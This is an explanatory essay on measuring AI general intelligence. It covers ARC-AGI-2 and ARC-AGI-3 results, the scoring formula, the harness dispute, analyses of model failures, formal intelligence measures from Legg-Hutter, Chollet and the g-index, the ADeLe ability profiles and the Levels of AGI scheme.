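AI systems could solve most of ARC-AGI-2 less than two years after its release. The best entry in the 2025 contest solved 24% of the private puzzles, and ARC Prize measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% late that year. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%. ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contest on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private puzzles and that three other teams also passed 85%. The winning programs can run offline, so their results are a separate achievement from those of the large commercial models.

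### How Gemini knew that 3 was green

The digits in our puzzle don't show that 3 stands for green. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain the colours, but the model's reasoning included the phrases "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)", which match ARC's colour code. The foundation concluded that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. It believes leading models have had enough exposure to this type of puzzle, "either incidentally or intentionally", to need less adaptation at test time.

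The colour code is good evidence that Gemini recognised the format, but weaker evidence that it had practised solving the puzzles. The code appears in public files and research articles, so a model could learn it without solving a single puzzle, and knowing the code doesn't reveal the rule in a new one. Familiarity with the usual kinds of rule would help much more. If most puzzles involve mirroring, counting, filling or moving shapes, a model that knows this can test a short list of ideas. Researchers could measure this advantage by presenting the same puzzles in an unusual form, such as with letters in place of the numbers, and seeing how far accuracy drops.

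### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, has 135 games, 25 public and 110 private. The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The games contain no letters or numbers and avoid conventions such as green for "go".

In the public game cd82, the screen shows a container, some paint and a pattern in the top left corner. A player can discover in a few moves that one key turns the container and another makes it dip or pour paint. The player must then work out that the container's position decides which side gets the paint, and guess that the pattern in the corner is a picture to copy. After that, the plan is simply to turn the container the right way and then dip.

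Later levels add new ideas to those in earlier levels. In the first level of ar25, objects move as mirror images of each other, and in the second, the player can move the line of reflection. According to *Memento 3* (2026), the last level of ls20 hides everything except the player's immediate surroundings.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one. The 100% figure is partly a result of this selection rule.

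### Working out a score

An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle, such as the third of five. If that person needed h actions and the agent needs a, then

level score = (h/a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. A level the agent doesn't complete scores 0%. No level can score more than 115%, so that one lucky shortcut cannot distort the result. (The equation printed in the technical report would allow 132%, but its text gives 115%, as does the version in *Memento 3*.)

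The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on, because the early levels are easy. The games have at least six levels, but the report's own examples use five, as does this invented one:

| Level | Person's actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 | 1.28 |
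| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | 16% | 4 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The total is 3.67 out of a possible 15, so the agent scores 24.5% for the game. Each game's score is also capped at the weighted share of levels completed. Here the cap is 10/15, or 67%, so it doesn't change the score. The score on the whole test is the plain average over all games.

Very different agents can get similar scores, so we need the results for each level to tell them apart. An agent that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. One that matches the person on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%.

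A score of 100% is also well above the human average, partly because the comparison for each level leaves out people who did not complete that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### What the early models got wrong

The best models scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. AI coding tools compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and people checked the findings.

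In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to copy the pattern, and it scored 0%.

Both models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a sand simulation and ls20 as Breakout, a game where a ball knocks out bricks. It wasted actions testing these wrong ideas. This fits Stuart Armstrong's view that language models are poor at finding the right concepts for an unfamiliar situation.

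Some successes were misleading too. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while relying on a false theory that clicking teleported its character, because the level was easy enough to complete despite the mistake. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept using the same theory and never recovered. Its success on the first level was therefore poor evidence of how it would do on the second.

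The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, often including the right one, but did not commit to any of them. In ar25, it identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Both models had found some of the rules, so part of the ability was already present. Their scores, both close to zero, would not have shown this or the difference in how they failed.

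### The harness dispute

OpenAI offered another explanation for this kind of behaviour after its GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. OpenAI attributed much of the low score to the foundation's testing software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the software removed the oldest part of this record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

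OpenAI then ran the model with two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning from move to move and one that summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth as much output. GPT-5.5's habit of returning to discarded ideas in ar25 may therefore have come partly from the harness, because a player who forgot their reasoning after each move would do the same. This explains Opus 4.7's failure in ka59 less well, because that model kept the same wrong idea.

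The foundation chose a plain set-up because it wanted to treat all models alike and to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who built the software around it, known as a harness. An early experiment had strengthened this view. Researchers, including a team at Duke University, built harnesses while looking at only three of the public games, and the foundation then tried the harnesses on the rest. With the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but it stayed at 0% on bp35. The foundation concluded that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. The example supports a milder conclusion, because the researchers had seen neither game and the harness still helped on one of them.

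Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's case. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as saying that general settings "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" are fair game if every customer can use them. He acknowledged that different settings make models harder to compare, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. (The comparison in the headline is itself uneven, since OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games, which are easier than the private ones behind official scores such as Opus 5's 30.2%.)

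The foundation now reports results for two harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the standard harness as one that carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep, and the provider adapter as one that preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. The scores below come from the foundation's technical report, its ARC Prize results page and Faisal's article:

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Best reported set-up |
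| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is a very large increase for two months. Many people compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% instead, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that those two scores come from different harnesses.

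The harness also changed how much Astra gained from thinking longer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its scores with the standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, they stayed between 98% and 100% over the same range, and Constantin reports 96.7% even with the effort set to "none". Astra seems to have spent much of its extra thinking under the standard harness recovering what it had already worked out.

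So ARC-AGI-3 measures the robustness of a model and its harness together. The adapter score is more useful to someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's software, and the standard score to someone who wants to know how well a model manages with whatever notes it chooses to keep. The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by about 2 percentage points with the best set-ups but loses by 11 with the standard harness.

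We should also distinguish harnesses that provide memory from those that provide knowledge of the games. People bring a working memory to any new problem, so giving one to a model doesn't make the problem less novel. Advice about when to restart a level does reduce the novelty, because a person worked it out by studying games of this type. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) examines why a harness designed for ARC-AGI-3 can beat a general one when both have the relevant information about the games. Two of the main differences were that the specialised harness organised the model's observations by level and attempt, and controlled when to restart. Custom harnesses can do extremely well on games their designers have seen. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three that reached 99% or more on the public games in July 2026, before Astra existed.

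Armstrong's view is that language models lack one essential ability and that people and software make up for it. As that view predicts, Astra's score fell by more than a third without the adapter. But the best score with the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months, so newer models needed much less of this kind of help.

### How Astra kept track of the games

ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into short sets of logical rules, written in a shorthand it invented. In the game s5i5, for example, its notes began "L8: hub q2", which gave the level and the direction a central part was facing, and then listed the lengths of the moving parts and the control for each operation. Astra could use such rules to plan, whereas Opus 4.7 had found individual effects but not the rules that connected them. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

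Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed this as support for his long-held view that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He also wrote that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is, which he called "THE key question", and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. It isn't clear how much of Astra's success came from the notation, because the network may also have tracked the game in ways that its notes don't show.

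Results from smaller systems suggest that written rules do help. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, based on an openly available language model, that tests ideas about a game with a few actions at a time. It records confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files, so it can still consult them when the conversation becomes too long. The agent scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the 2026 contest, and its network was not trained on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than to any single component. If such agents had lacked only one ingredient, we would expect a single change to have made most of the difference. But Frieder built the system for this contest, so some of the robustness came from its designer.

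### A threshold, a steep slope or a familiar test?

When the best scores were still below 1%, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. Scores later improved rapidly, and the foundation called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" but did not claim that Astra was AGI.

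The scoring rule by itself would make gradual progress look sudden. An agent has to pass each level to reach the next, late levels count most, and the rule squares the agent's efficiency. Suppose that four successive versions of an agent improve steadily, and that each version has the same chance of passing every level it reaches. The expected scores for a game with five levels are:

| Chance of passing each level | Actions compared with a person | Expected score |
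| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4 times as many | 0.1% |
| 50% | Twice as many | 3% |
| 80% | 1.25 times as many | 29% |
| 95% | The same | 83% |

The second version, for instance, has a 50% chance of passing level 1, a 25% chance of passing levels 1 and 2, and so on. Multiplying these chances by the level weights and dividing by 15 gives 11.9%, and its slow play reduces the score to a quarter of that. The four scores resemble the real ones between March and November, although the agent never gained a new kind of ability. Because the numbers are invented, they show only that the rise can occur without a threshold. The share of levels that each real model passed, and the actions it used, would be a better guide than the total score.

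Many models have also scored in between. On the ARC Prize results page, Grok 4.7 has 10%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 35% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 72%. If the ability were either present or absent, we might expect most models to score close to 0% or 100%. The intermediate scores are therefore fairly good evidence against the strict all-or-nothing claim, at least for these games. However, a model could score 35% by mastering about a third of the games and failing the rest completely. Opus 4.6 came close to this pattern of mastery and failure on tr87 and bp35.

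The choice of tasks also contributes to the pattern. The foundation looks for problems that people can solve and current AI cannot, and replaces each test as AI catches up. AI scores on new tests therefore start near zero by design. ImageNet-A had a similar effect because its designers selected photographs that one classifier got wrong.

Familiarity could explain part of the rise, though more plausibly for the grid puzzles than for the games. The foundation kept most of the games private and made them unlike the public ones. Practice on some games may also not help much with others. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro worked through a series of tasks and could keep what it had learned. Compared with a copy whose memory the researchers had wiped, this saved 37% of the cost on ARC-AGI-2 tasks it had seen and 13% on ARC-AGI-3 tasks it had seen, but nothing on new tasks. But this was one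 model that learned by storing information, and training a network on millions of similar games might transfer much better. The games' format has also been public since a preview in 2025, so developers have had time to prepare for it.

A change of format is a stronger test of whether success carries over. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Part of that drop came from the harness, and the games require exploration, which the grid puzzles do not. Even so, its skill with grid puzzles carried over poorly. Sonnet 5.5 scored lower on the grid puzzles, with 84%, but scored 72% on the games.

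Faisal reports that the foundation plans to change the format again with ARC-AGI-4, due in the first quarter of 2027, which will have tasks that require inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones. If models that have mastered ARC-AGI-3 start near zero on it, that alone will not show that their earlier success was narrow, because the foundation will have chosen tasks that they find hard. How they improve will be more informative. If they catch up only after training on similar tasks, the test will have become familiar. If later models do well with general software and no such practice, that will be much better evidence of robustness to novel problems.

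## Measuring the range of tasks a system can handle

A system could master every ARC-AGI game and still fail at drafting a contract or planning a journey. Researchers have therefore proposed measures that cover many kinds of task. The two best-known formulas cannot be calculated exactly. Newer measures use a system's results at different levels of difficulty, and one set of them can predict fairly well how a system will do on tasks outside the test.

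### Legg and Hutter's sum

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here the agent π is a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of those environments. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Υ(π) is the agent's score.

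The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments far more weight than complex ones. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about 1/1,000, and one with a 20-bit program about 1/1,000,000. Complex environments are much more numerous, but those beyond some level of complexity still share only a small fraction of the total weight. This is because Legg and Hutter use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which guarantees that all the weights add up to at most 1. The formula avoids the no-free-lunch result as our oatmeal taster did, by assuming that simple worlds matter more.

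K depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", in which we write the programs. A language with a built-in chessboard can describe chess in very few bits. Suppose there are only four environments. The agent Narrow earns the full reward in A and nothing elsewhere, while Broad earns 0.2 in A and the full reward in the other three:

| Environment | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 | Narrow's reward | Broad's reward |
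| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/4 | 1/32 | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1/32 | 1/32 | 0 | 1 |

On machine 1, Narrow scores 0.25 and Broad 0.21, even though Narrow succeeds in only one environment. On machine 2, the same agents score 0.03 and 0.35, because the language for describing their environments is different.

An environment's complexity can differ between two languages by at most the length of a fixed program that translates between them. That is reassuring for environments that take millions of bits to describe, but a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight in the score by a factor of about 1,000. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent that a computer could run, a suitable choice of machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

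The sum is also impossible to compute. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general procedure can tell us which. Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) say in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* that the definition is of no practical use for scoring an agent because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness approximated the sum by generating random programs in a very small programming language, using them as environments and averaging the agents' rewards. Short programs turn up more often by chance, so nobody has to calculate K, though the result still depends on the programming language.

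Legg and Hutter's measure treats intelligence as a matter of degree, since an agent can score anything from 0 to 1. But the score doesn't show where the reward came from or how well prepared the agent was. An agent with a built-in routine for each of the simplest environments could collect much of the available score if it could tell which environment it was in. In Chollet's terms, the developer rather than the agent would have solved those problems.

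### Chollet's ratio

Chollet designed his own formula to discount that kind of preparation. He argues that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it with abilities that are useful elsewhere, because nobody is born knowing chess. We cannot infer the same about a chess program. He therefore measures how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into new skill. In words, intelligence is the skill a system reaches, weighted by how far it had to generalise, per unit of prior knowledge and experience. In a slightly simplified notation:

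I = the average, over tasks T, of ω × θ × (the sum, over curricula C, of p × GD / (P + E))

- T is a task from whatever range of tasks we have chosen.
- θ is the skill that we require on the task, and ω is how much we value it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and p is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to the required skill.
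- GD is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that neither the training solution nor the system's built-in knowledge supplies.
- P is the system's prior knowledge, as a share of the solution.
- E is the relevant information that the system gains from training, on the same scale. Repeating an example adds nothing to it.

Take two invented systems that both reach a required skill of 90% on one task, with a single curriculum and with ω and p equal to 1:

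| | GD | P | E | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.90 |
| Specialist | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.1 / 1.0 = 0.09 |

An ordinary test would rank them equally, but on Chollet's formula Learner is ten times as intelligent.

The formula also contains a performance threshold. A system that reaches at most 89% on this task scores zero for it, because none of its curricula bring it to the threshold. Chollet's second version removes the threshold by using the highest skill a system can reach.

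Nobody has calculated either version for a real AI system, because GD, P and E all depend on the lengths of shortest programs. The ARC-AGI tests apply some of the ideas, but none measures how much knowledge and experience a system had before the test, so they cannot provide the ratio's denominator.

### A version that a computer can calculate

Venkatasubramanian and colleagues replaced the uncomputable parts with approximations and called the result the g-index. An AI system receives an instruction in English, such as to search Google and save the results, and must write a program as a diagram of connected steps. A scoring program compares this diagram with a reference solution. If the diagrams have n₁ and n₂ steps, and m steps match in both content and connections, the difference between them is 1 − m²/(n₁ × n₂). For two four-step programs that share three steps, the difference is 1 − 9/16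 = 0.44, so the system's performance is 0.56.

The same comparison measures how new a task is, by comparing its reference solution with the most similar program in the training data. Searching Google differs by 0.30 from searching Google and saving the results in a spreadsheet, and by 0.99 from replying to a message on Telegram. Each task then contributes

√(e^(12θ) × the sum, over training domains, of W × e^(10Ω) / (ρ + E))

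to the index, which is the average of these contributions. Here θ is the system's performance, and Ω is the difference between the task and the nearest program in one domain of the training data. W is a weight that shrinks as the number of training examples in that domain grows. The constant ρ stands for prior knowledge, and E is the base-2 logarithm of the amount of computing that went into training.

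Brute force seems to raise the score more easily than Venkatasubramanian and colleagues say, judging by their own numbers. Because E is a logarithm, a thousand times as much computing adds only 10 to it. If that takes ρ + E from 40 to 50, the contribution falls by 11%. Raising performance from 0.90 to 0.92 increases the contribution by 13%, which more than makes up for the loss. They also treat prior knowledge as a constant, so the index ignores one of the two things Chollet wanted to discount.

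They conclude from their formula that general intelligence comes in degrees. This is weak evidence about the systems themselves, because a formula that can produce any positive number will place systems on a spectrum even if they differ in kind.

### Capability and generality

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted to separate how much a system can do from how evenly it does it. They start with the success curve, with difficulty on the horizontal axis. Let h be the difficulty of a problem and ψ(h) the system's success rate at that difficulty. Then

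- capability Ψ is the area under the curve, ∫ψ(h) dh
- spread S is √(2 × ∫h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)
- generality is 1/S.

The integral in the second line is larger when the system's successes are on harder problems. Spread therefore measures how far the successes extend beyond the most compact arrangement, in which the system solves every problem up to some difficulty and none above it.

Three invented agents face problems of difficulty 0 to 5. Reliable solves everything up to difficulty 3 and nothing harder. Patchy solves 60% of the problems at each difficulty. Backwards fails at everything up to difficulty 2 and solves everything harder.

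| | Capability Ψ | ∫h ψ(h) dh | S² | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | 3 × 1 = 3 | 4.5 | 9 − 9 = 0 | 0 | Infinite |
| Patchy | 5 × 0.6 = 3 | 7.5 | 15 − 9 = 6 | 2.4 | 0.41 |
| Backwards | 3 × 1 = 3 | 10.5 | 21 − 9 = 12 | 3.5 | 0.29 |

All three agents have the same capability, so only their generality differs. (S² works like a variance. If the success curve falls in the shape of a normal distribution, S is that distribution's standard deviation.)

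The most general agent on this measure has a step-shaped curve, meaning that it solves every problem below some difficulty limit and none above it. Its success on any single problem is therefore all-or-nothing, but its capability is a matter of degree because the limit can be at 3, 3.1 or anywhere else.

A step-shaped curve makes an agent predictable. If Reliable solves one problem, we know it will solve every easier one. If two agents both have perfect steps, the more capable one can do everything the other can, so we can rank them without deciding which tasks matter more. Patchy's capability of 3 is far less informative, because its curve would be the same whether it had a 60% chance on every problem or solved every problem in three subjects out of five and none in the other two.

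The results depend on the measure of difficulty. In one experiment, rats had to pick out a new smell from among up to 71 they had already met. Researchers usually score this task by counting correct choices before the first mistake, which assumes that a rat's memory is perfect up to a limit. Most of the ten rats made some mistakes early on but still did fairly well near the end, so their generality was low. Either rats have no sharp limit on their memory for smells, or the number of smells is not what makes a choice difficult for them.

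If difficulty is measured well, low generality can show that a system is a specialist. In a test that asked for missing letters in a series, two simple programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet did very well overall. But they missed some easy series that followed other patterns, and they had lower generality than most of the 48 people who took the test. People are not perfectly general either. Of 496 people who attempted a set of mazes, 13% did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones.

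The experiments tested skills that the people, animals and programs already had, so they do not show what happens as problems become less familiar. But we can put unfamiliarity on the horizontal axis. Capability then measures how far from its experience a system can go, and generality measures how sharply its success ends. If we give each level a width of 1, Step and Slope, the two invented systems with the same average over six levels of unfamiliarity, both have a capability of 3, but Step's S² is 0 and Slope's is 3.4.

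### Rating what a task demands

A single difficulty score cannot show why a system fails. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (preprint 2025, *Nature* 2026) splits difficulty into separate demands. Its method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), uses the language model GPT-4o to rate each test question from 0 to 5+ on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are volume, which reflects how long the task would take a competent person, and atypicality, which reflects how uncommon the question is. A separate score records how hard it is to guess the answer.

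For example, a story in which somebody moves Sally's marble while she is away, so she will look in the wrong place, might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Ten easy additions that all have to be right require no more quantitative reasoning than one, but they score higher for volume. Separating volume from reasoning would help with the Tower of Hanoi, where extra disks add moves without changing the rules.

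Each scale has written descriptions and three example questions for every level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l, which is almost everyone at level 1, one person in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The researchers did not check these proportions with real people. They compared 900 of GPT-4o's ratings with those of five people and found good agreement on every scale. However, the five people had helped write the paper, so they may have understood the scales better than outsiders would.

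Atypicality is the closest of the scales to novelty. It rates a question by how likely it is to have appeared on the internet or in textbooks and tests. A question gets the same rating for every system, so the scale can only approximate how new the question is to a particular system.

### From ratings to an ability profile

The ADeLe collection contains 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. To estimate one ability, the researchers plot a model's success rate against how much of that ability the questions demand. At each level of demand, they leave out questions rated higher on any other scale, so that difficult logic in a science question, for example, does not lower the estimate of the model's scientific ability. They then fit an S-shaped curve and define the model's ability as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

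The language model Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered 62% of the 3,785 questions that remained for knowledge of natural science, and its ability was 4.3. If the test had contained 500 copies of each level-5 question, its accuracy would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would have stayed the same. An average score depends on both the model's ability and the examiner's choice of questions, and this method largely separates the two.

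Success fell steeply as questions required more attention to detail or a better sense of what one does and does not know, and more gently as they required more knowledge of social science. So a single model can look more like Step on one kind of demand and more like Slope on another. But the fitting method limits what we can conclude from the shapes of the curves. It assumes an S-shaped curve and adds an artificial point with zero success at level 20, and this point counts for half of the total weight. The estimated ability of a strong model that still does well at level 5 depends partly on this assumption.

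The profiles help explain why some studies find that language models can reason and others find that they can't. A small DeepSeek model had ability levels between 4.2 and 4.5 in three kinds of reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically demand levels 0 to 2 of these abilities, but 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, where some demands are 4 or 5. It scored 59.1% on GPQA, which is also supposed to test reasoning. This was lower than its score on the easy version of OlymMATH, which demands more reasoning than GPQA but much less knowledge of science. In a 2026 note on the method, the ADeLe Team concludes that AI can reason, "but only up to a point", and that ADeLe can locate that point for each model.

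### Predicting success on unseen tasks

If a profile describes real abilities, it should help to predict results on other tasks. In the preprint's example, a system with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 in four abilities will probably fail at a task that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low, although the others are more than sufficient. For the actual predictions, the researchers trained a small statistical program for each of 15 models. Each program used a question's 19 ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly.

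Suppose we pick one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong. A useful predictor should have given the first a higher chance of success. The researchers report how often this happens, a figure known as the AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5. They also report the calibration error, which is the typical gap between the predicted and actual success rates:

| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
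| --- | --- | --- |
| New questions from tasks in the predictor's training data | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions matched the program that used the ratings on familiar tasks, scoring 0.84, but it fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. It also needed about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while the program with the ratings needed four seconds on a laptop chip. A task's general demands therefore seem to predict success on new material better than the details of its wording.

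An AUROC of 0.75 makes the predictor useful but far from perfect, since it puts one in four pairs of questions in the wrong order. The preprint reports that most of the decline on new benchmarks came from reasoning models. The figures might also be lower on messier problems. The researchers excluded tasks that require long answers or have several valid ones, then removed about 12% of the questions because two AI graders could not confidently agree on whether an answer was right.

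The tasks were new to the predictor, but some models may have trained on them, because all 20 benchmarks were public. The results therefore show that we can predict success on tasks we have not tested, but not that models can handle problems unlike any in their training. To test that, researchers could apply the same ratings to problems written after a model's training ended. If the model did worse than predicted, the shortfall would measure how much the unfamiliarity lowered its score.

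The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, dates from 2024. The collection has few questions at level 5, so without harder questions it would be a poor measure of current models' limits. But because the scales are absolute, researchers can add questions at levels 6 or 7 without recalculating the abilities of older models. The ADeLe Team has called for new versions with such questions.

### When one ability is missing

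Most tasks require several abilities at once, so any prediction needs a rule for combining them. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, compare rules of this sort. For each ability, they subtract the task's demand from the system's level and call the result the margin. Suppose a system's planning is 2 above what a task demands, but its grasp of how objects behave is 1 below. With no other adjustment, three possible rules give these predictions:

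| Rule | Combined margin | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strengths make up for weaknesses (the average) | 0.5 | 62% |
| Weaknesses count for more (a "soft minimum") | −0.36 | 41% |
| Only the weakest ability counts | −1 | 27% |

The choice of rule affects whether robustness can fail suddenly. If strengths make up for weaknesses, a system with one poor ability will do somewhat worse on many tasks. If the weakest ability decides the outcome, the same system may do very well until a task requires that ability. Stuart Armstrong's view that language models are strong in most respects but lack one essential ability assumes something close to this weakest-ability rule.

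Prunty and colleagues use the middle rule because it was the best compromise for recovering the known abilities of 20 simulated agents. But those agents followed the same rule, so the result isn't evidence of how real abilities combine. The researchers leave that question for future work.

The researchers then profiled six language models on eight broad abilities, using 19,535 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, and its largest lead was in planning, where it scored 4.25 and the next model scored 2.37. All six had similar profiles, with high scores for factual memory and language and low scores for reasoning about objects. But a 4 on one ability's scale is not equivalent to a 4 on another's, so the similarity may partly reflect the scales. Comparing two models on the same ability is safer. The researchers also asked 410 employees which abilities their work requires, and combined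 their answers with the profiles into a suitability score for each type of work. The score ranks candidates for a trial but does not predict how often a system would succeed.

Other researchers have extended such predictions to agents, which take many actions to complete a task. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) estimates how hard a task is before any agent has tried it, using results from 5,230 tasks and 497 combinations of a model and a harness. Its measure of difficulty is based on agents' results, so unlike ADeLe's ratings, it depends on which systems were tested. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts success on individual programming tasks. It found that the existing code, the tests and the correct solution all improved its difficulty estimates beyond what the problem description alone allowed. For a truly novel problem, however, nobody has the solution yet, so it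 can't be used to predict success. The method also treats each model and each harness as a separate category, so it cannot yet make predictions for one that is missing from its data.

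## Levels and performance thresholds

A profile of 18 abilities is too detailed for many purposes. Companies, regulators and forecasters often want a simpler statement, such as that a system has reached human level. Several schemes divide graded ability into levels, or reduce it to one number with a pass mark. The cut-off designers choose can determine whether a system seems to have a general ability, and whether steady progress looks sudden.

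### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed a scheme called Levels of AGI, which grades systems by comparing them with people. Their examples date from September 2023:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Crowd-work on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
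| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a comparison of English writing leaves out people who are not fluent in English. The choice of comparison group can change a program's level. Suppose one adult in ten plays chess well, and a program beats half of those players and all other adults. The program is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, which makes it Competent, but it would be at the 95th percentile of all adults, which would make it Expert.

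The labels "narrow" and "general" are separate from the level. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks. In 2023 the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but Emerging at most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall.

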